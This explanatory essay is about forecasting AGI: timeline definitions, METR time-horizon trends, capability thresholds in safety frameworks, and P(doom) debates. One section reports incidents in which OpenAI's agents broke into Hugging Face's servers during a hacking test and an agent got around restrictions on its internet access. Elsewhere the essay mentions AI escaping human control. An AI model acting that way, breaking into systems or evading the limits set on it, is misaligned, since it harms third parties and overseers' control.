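Nobody can yet compare forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) with what happened, as central bankers and epidemic modellers could with their forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It cites an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

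Sarma and colleagues accept that AI forecasts are reflexive. Predictions of fast progress attract money and talent, which may speed it up, but they can also provoke regulation that slows it down. Sarma and colleagues still don't argue against forecasting, since a shared forecast can help people coordinate.

Their example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later revised his estimate to every two years. The American semiconductor industry used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so companies and investors could plan around the same targets. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace with the trend.

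Nobody knows how much more slowly chips would have improved without the roadmaps, and the roadmaps worked only because engineers kept finding ways to meet the targets. A widely believed date for AGI might persuade companies to spend more, but the extra spending wouldn't guarantee AGI by then.

### Forecasts as scenarios

RAND mainly advises using AI forecasts to structure scenarios. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for the early arrival of AGI without first agreeing how likely it is, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic policies.

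They recommend observable triggers for reassessing plans that assume AGI is far off. One is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

But they warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. Their warning is sensible, but a government that promises only to reassess can easily do nothing. It would be easier to hold to account if it also promised to publish its reassessment within, say, two months.

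Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made the models, although the report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The models' role is a reason to check the report's figures against the original studies, though readers can still judge its arguments on their merits.

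### The conditions behind the dates

News stories about AI forecasts often report little more than the predicted year. The forecasts also define what counts as crossing the threshold, and usually assume something about what happens before then.

Four examples show how much these details differ. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel in spring 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The forecasting website Metaculus combines its users' probability distributions, and the date below comes from its July 2026 list of questions on AGI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published its latest dates in November 2026. Those dates, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), are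 for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher".

| Forecast | Date | What counts as a crossing | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's survey | 2047 (median) | Machines outperform people at every task | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2050 (median) | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 |
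| Metaculus | October 2032 (median) | A general AI system passes a set of tests and its developer announces it publicly | None |
| AI Futures Project | "Likely" in 2027 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The definition of a threshold can by itself move the forecast date by decades. Grace's respondents gave 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues note that different wordings of the same question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

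The year 2050 in the second row applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave that a median chance of 80%. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would misstate that person's view, which is that AGI will more likely arrive later or never.

Lifland and colleagues say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", but their subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", omits this assumption. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) included the condition in the article but not in the headline, which told Chinese readers that a super AI researcher might arrive next year.

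The missing words matter because the forecasters themselves are campaigning for a slowdown. Suppose "likely" means a 65% chance in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a slowdown would reduce that to 15%. If the chance of a slowdown is 40%, the overall chance is

0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 15% = 45%

so an event that is likely under the stated condition is slightly less likely than not overall. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The two forecasts may be closer than they look, depending on how likely he thinks a slowdown is.

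It makes sense to forecast the technology separately from the politics, because a forecaster can be better at one than the other. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) cites the record of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI Futures forecasts, whose technical predictions have mostly held up while many of his political and cultural ones haven't. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete independently. A government deciding whether to slow AI down can use a forecast that assumes no slowdown as it stands, but a student choosing a career also has to estimate the chance of a slowdown.

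The AI Futures team's probabilities also made its mistakes visible. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. His forecast was the team's most aggressive, but he still gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. After a new investigation of Anthropic, the team concluded that this had probably happened and moved its dates earlier.

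### From 16 hours to 160

Much of this forecasting uses the 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. A horizon of 16 hours means tasks that take a skilled person about two working days.

AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains why METR chose one working month, about 167 hours, as a threshold for transformative AI. A month is long enough to write a large software application, and new employees start to be useful after about a month. This threshold would also meet RAND's trigger of software projects that last several weeks.

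In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its time horizon at 16 hours or more. Growing tenfold from 16 hours to a round 160 would take about 3.3 doublings, since log₂ 10 is about 3.3. The time needed depends on which trend continues. The dates below are counted from March 2026.

| If the horizon doubles every | Time to reach 160 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
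| 89 days, METR's trend since 2024 | About 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months, a common later estimate | About 13 months | April 2027 |
| 7 months, METR's original long-run trend | About 23 months | February 2028 |

"January 2027 to February 2028" is therefore a set of conditional forecasts, one for each growth rate, with no stated chance of being right.

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR then used. Researchers need enough long tasks that a model fails to find the length at which it succeeds half the time. If it can do nearly everything in the set, they can tell only that its horizon is long. If the true figure in March was 32 hours, one of the 3.3 doublings had already happened, and each date in the table should be three to seven months earlier.

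METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. A model could therefore have a time horizon above 160 hours on programming tasks and still be a poor substitute for a researcher.

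Changing the tasks can change the trend too. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models hadn't changed.

Independent checks suggest that the growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take over each task changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every four months, an error that large would shift an estimate of 13 months to anywhere between about 8 and 18 months.

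The calculation also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that this is not so. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the past growth may therefore have been unusually easy. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year. The step to 160 hours would take 12 months at that rate, but it predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as one source of rapid gains ran out.

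Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours or less. Getting from three hours to 160 hours takes 5.7 doublings, or 23 months at four months each. The date would then be September 2028, later than every date in the table, without assuming slower growth.

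To make a range checkable, a forecaster needs to write down all these choices and a probability. For example, a forecaster could write, "If no leading developer pauses training for more than three months before 2028, there is an 80% chance that a public model first reaches a 50% horizon of 160 hours on METR's November 2026 tasks between January 2027 and February 2028." The forecaster should also state what happens if METR doesn't test the model in time, since METR says it may skip some releases. The 80% is only an illustration, and the evidence above would make it hard to defend.

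### Thresholds that set off safeguards

AI developers' safety frameworks tie safeguards to capabilities instead of dates. A developer names a capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises specific safeguards once a model has it. The promise applies whether that happens next year or in 2040, so nobody has to agree on timelines first.

Safeguards take time to build. If a security upgrade takes a year and task horizons double every four months, models will be able to handle tasks eight times as long by the time the upgrade is ready. A developer that waits until it observes a model crossing a capability threshold may act too late, so in practice it needs a forecast.

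*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI.

The threshold soon became hard to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that test scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes 2, so the estimate can't settle whether the pace of progress has doubled. METR guessed that AI accounted for about four fifths of the extra speed, and the AI Futures team used that guess to arrive at a factor of about 1.7. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't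 work on the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July.

On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model probably didn't meet the threshold. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, and quotes the filing in which the company says it decided this "based on what we expect from future models" and not on what it had observed from current ones.

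So a forecast set off the rule, as with the water board's trigger. The forecast can still come true if the safeguards only protect models from theft, since those needn't slow research. But if the safeguards slow research enough, progress may never double, and critics could then say Anthropic raised a false alarm. Anthropic could avoid this by stating that its forecast assumes no new safeguards.

Outsiders also have trouble checking such a decision. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of the assessment. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details could give other companies a roadmap for going faster. That concern seems fair, but withholding the evidence leaves the company largely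 in charge of deciding whether it has crossed its own threshold.

The company can also change its promises. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The earlier pledge made sense as a forecast of Anthropic's behaviour only while people expected the company to keep it. Like a central bank's guidance, it depended on reputation, and the temptation to abandon it grew as competitors caught up.

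### Have forecasts changed the course of AI?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading laboratories to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. It presents his call as a response to several hacking incidents that year, in which AI agents acted on their own.

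Incidents also explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses. Responding to them did not require anyone to believe a forecast about 2027. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, as it described in *Path to Astra*. In September, it stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also says its safety research began growing significantly faster after the Hugging Face incident.

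Forecasts may still have influenced how people responded to the incidents. If everyone had expected AI to stop improving, a break-in would have justified isolating the agents better, but hardly slowing the whole industry. Amodei's call makes the most sense if later models will be more dangerous than current ones. Nobody can say how much of its support came from that expectation, because the warnings and the incidents reached the same people in the same few months.

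The order of events is clearer in the case of METR's November assessment. After METR published its measurement, forecasters brought their dates forward, and several of them called for a pause. Lifland and colleagues describe a pause as incredibly urgent if their 2027 date is right. Zvi reports that the researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause after predicting very rapid progress. These forecasts clearly changed what people said, but there is no evidence yet that they changed how fast anyone trained a model.

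There is also little sign of a general slowdown. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier while Amodei, its chief executive, was asking the industry to slow down, though METR's data end only a few weeks after his essay. In *AI #197*, Zvi calls OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra the latest leading model in early December, so the company's pauses don't seem to have delayed it for long. He also reports that Amodei had published a second essay, with proposals for legislation.

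Forecasts of powerful AI may also speed up development by persuading investors to fund it and rivals to hurry. Nobody has measured either effect, so it isn't clear whether publishing an earlier date makes AGI arrive sooner or later. A forecaster therefore can't calculate a fixed point for AI, as the hydrologist did for a drought, but she can still give a probability for each policy.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

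In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was above 10% "within the next decade". People in the field call such estimates P(doom), and critics have objected to them much more strongly than to forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) says in *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* that many predictions are attempts to gain power and that most of them contain "veiled orders". An executive who predicts that his product will change history wants people to buy it, and if they do, his prediction comes true. One who predicts disaster may want people to trust him to prevent it. She advises readers to ask who made a prediction, what evidence they have and who gains if people believe it.

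These are good questions, especially when a company is about to sell shares to the public, but they also apply to ranges and scenarios. "AI will transform every industry within a decade" contains no probability and still sells products. Véliz also says that predictions fulfil themselves only if people believe them and act accordingly. This fits a sales forecast better than a warning of extinction, because people who believe the warning have a strong reason to prevent extinction, though they might try to do so by giving more power to the company that issued the warning.

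Her example also shows how easily a deadline can change. She describes a prediction of more than a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030. She doesn't say who made it, but if she meant Hubinger's statement, she has shortened his deadline from a decade to about four years.

In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist and journalist Tim Harford doubts that the numbers help. He says the usual cure for vague predictions is to define the event, set a deadline and wait, but this isn't much use when the event is everyone's death. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

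Harford also thinks forecasters can get a number right and still overlook a more important question. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They hadn't asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't have saved the business. Similarly, people can compare a 5% P(doom) with a 20% one without discussing how AI might kill anyone or what would stop it.

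He does describe a more promising use of numbers. Philip Tetlock, who has long criticised experts for vague predictions, is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI. The disasters range from losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. The smaller ones are likely enough that people can eventually compare the forecasts with what happened.

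The systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The 2050 forecast and Hubinger's can't both be right. If AI killed everyone within ten years, it would also have killed a billion people by 2050, so extinction within ten years can't be the more likely of the two.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can forecast well. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the best specialised AI forecasters score 68.8 on ForecastBench and the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, on a scale where answering 50% to every question earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. But the humans answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

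Good scores on ordinary questions also wouldn't show that a system can judge the risk of extinction. A forecaster might correctly predict how often AI causes a billion-pound loss, because such losses come from software faults and fraud, but know nothing about whether a much more capable system would escape human control. Tracking smaller disasters helps forecast the largest ones only if they have similar causes. The project's forecasts would be more useful to governments if they also gave the chance of each disaster under different rules, such as with and without independent testing before a model is released.
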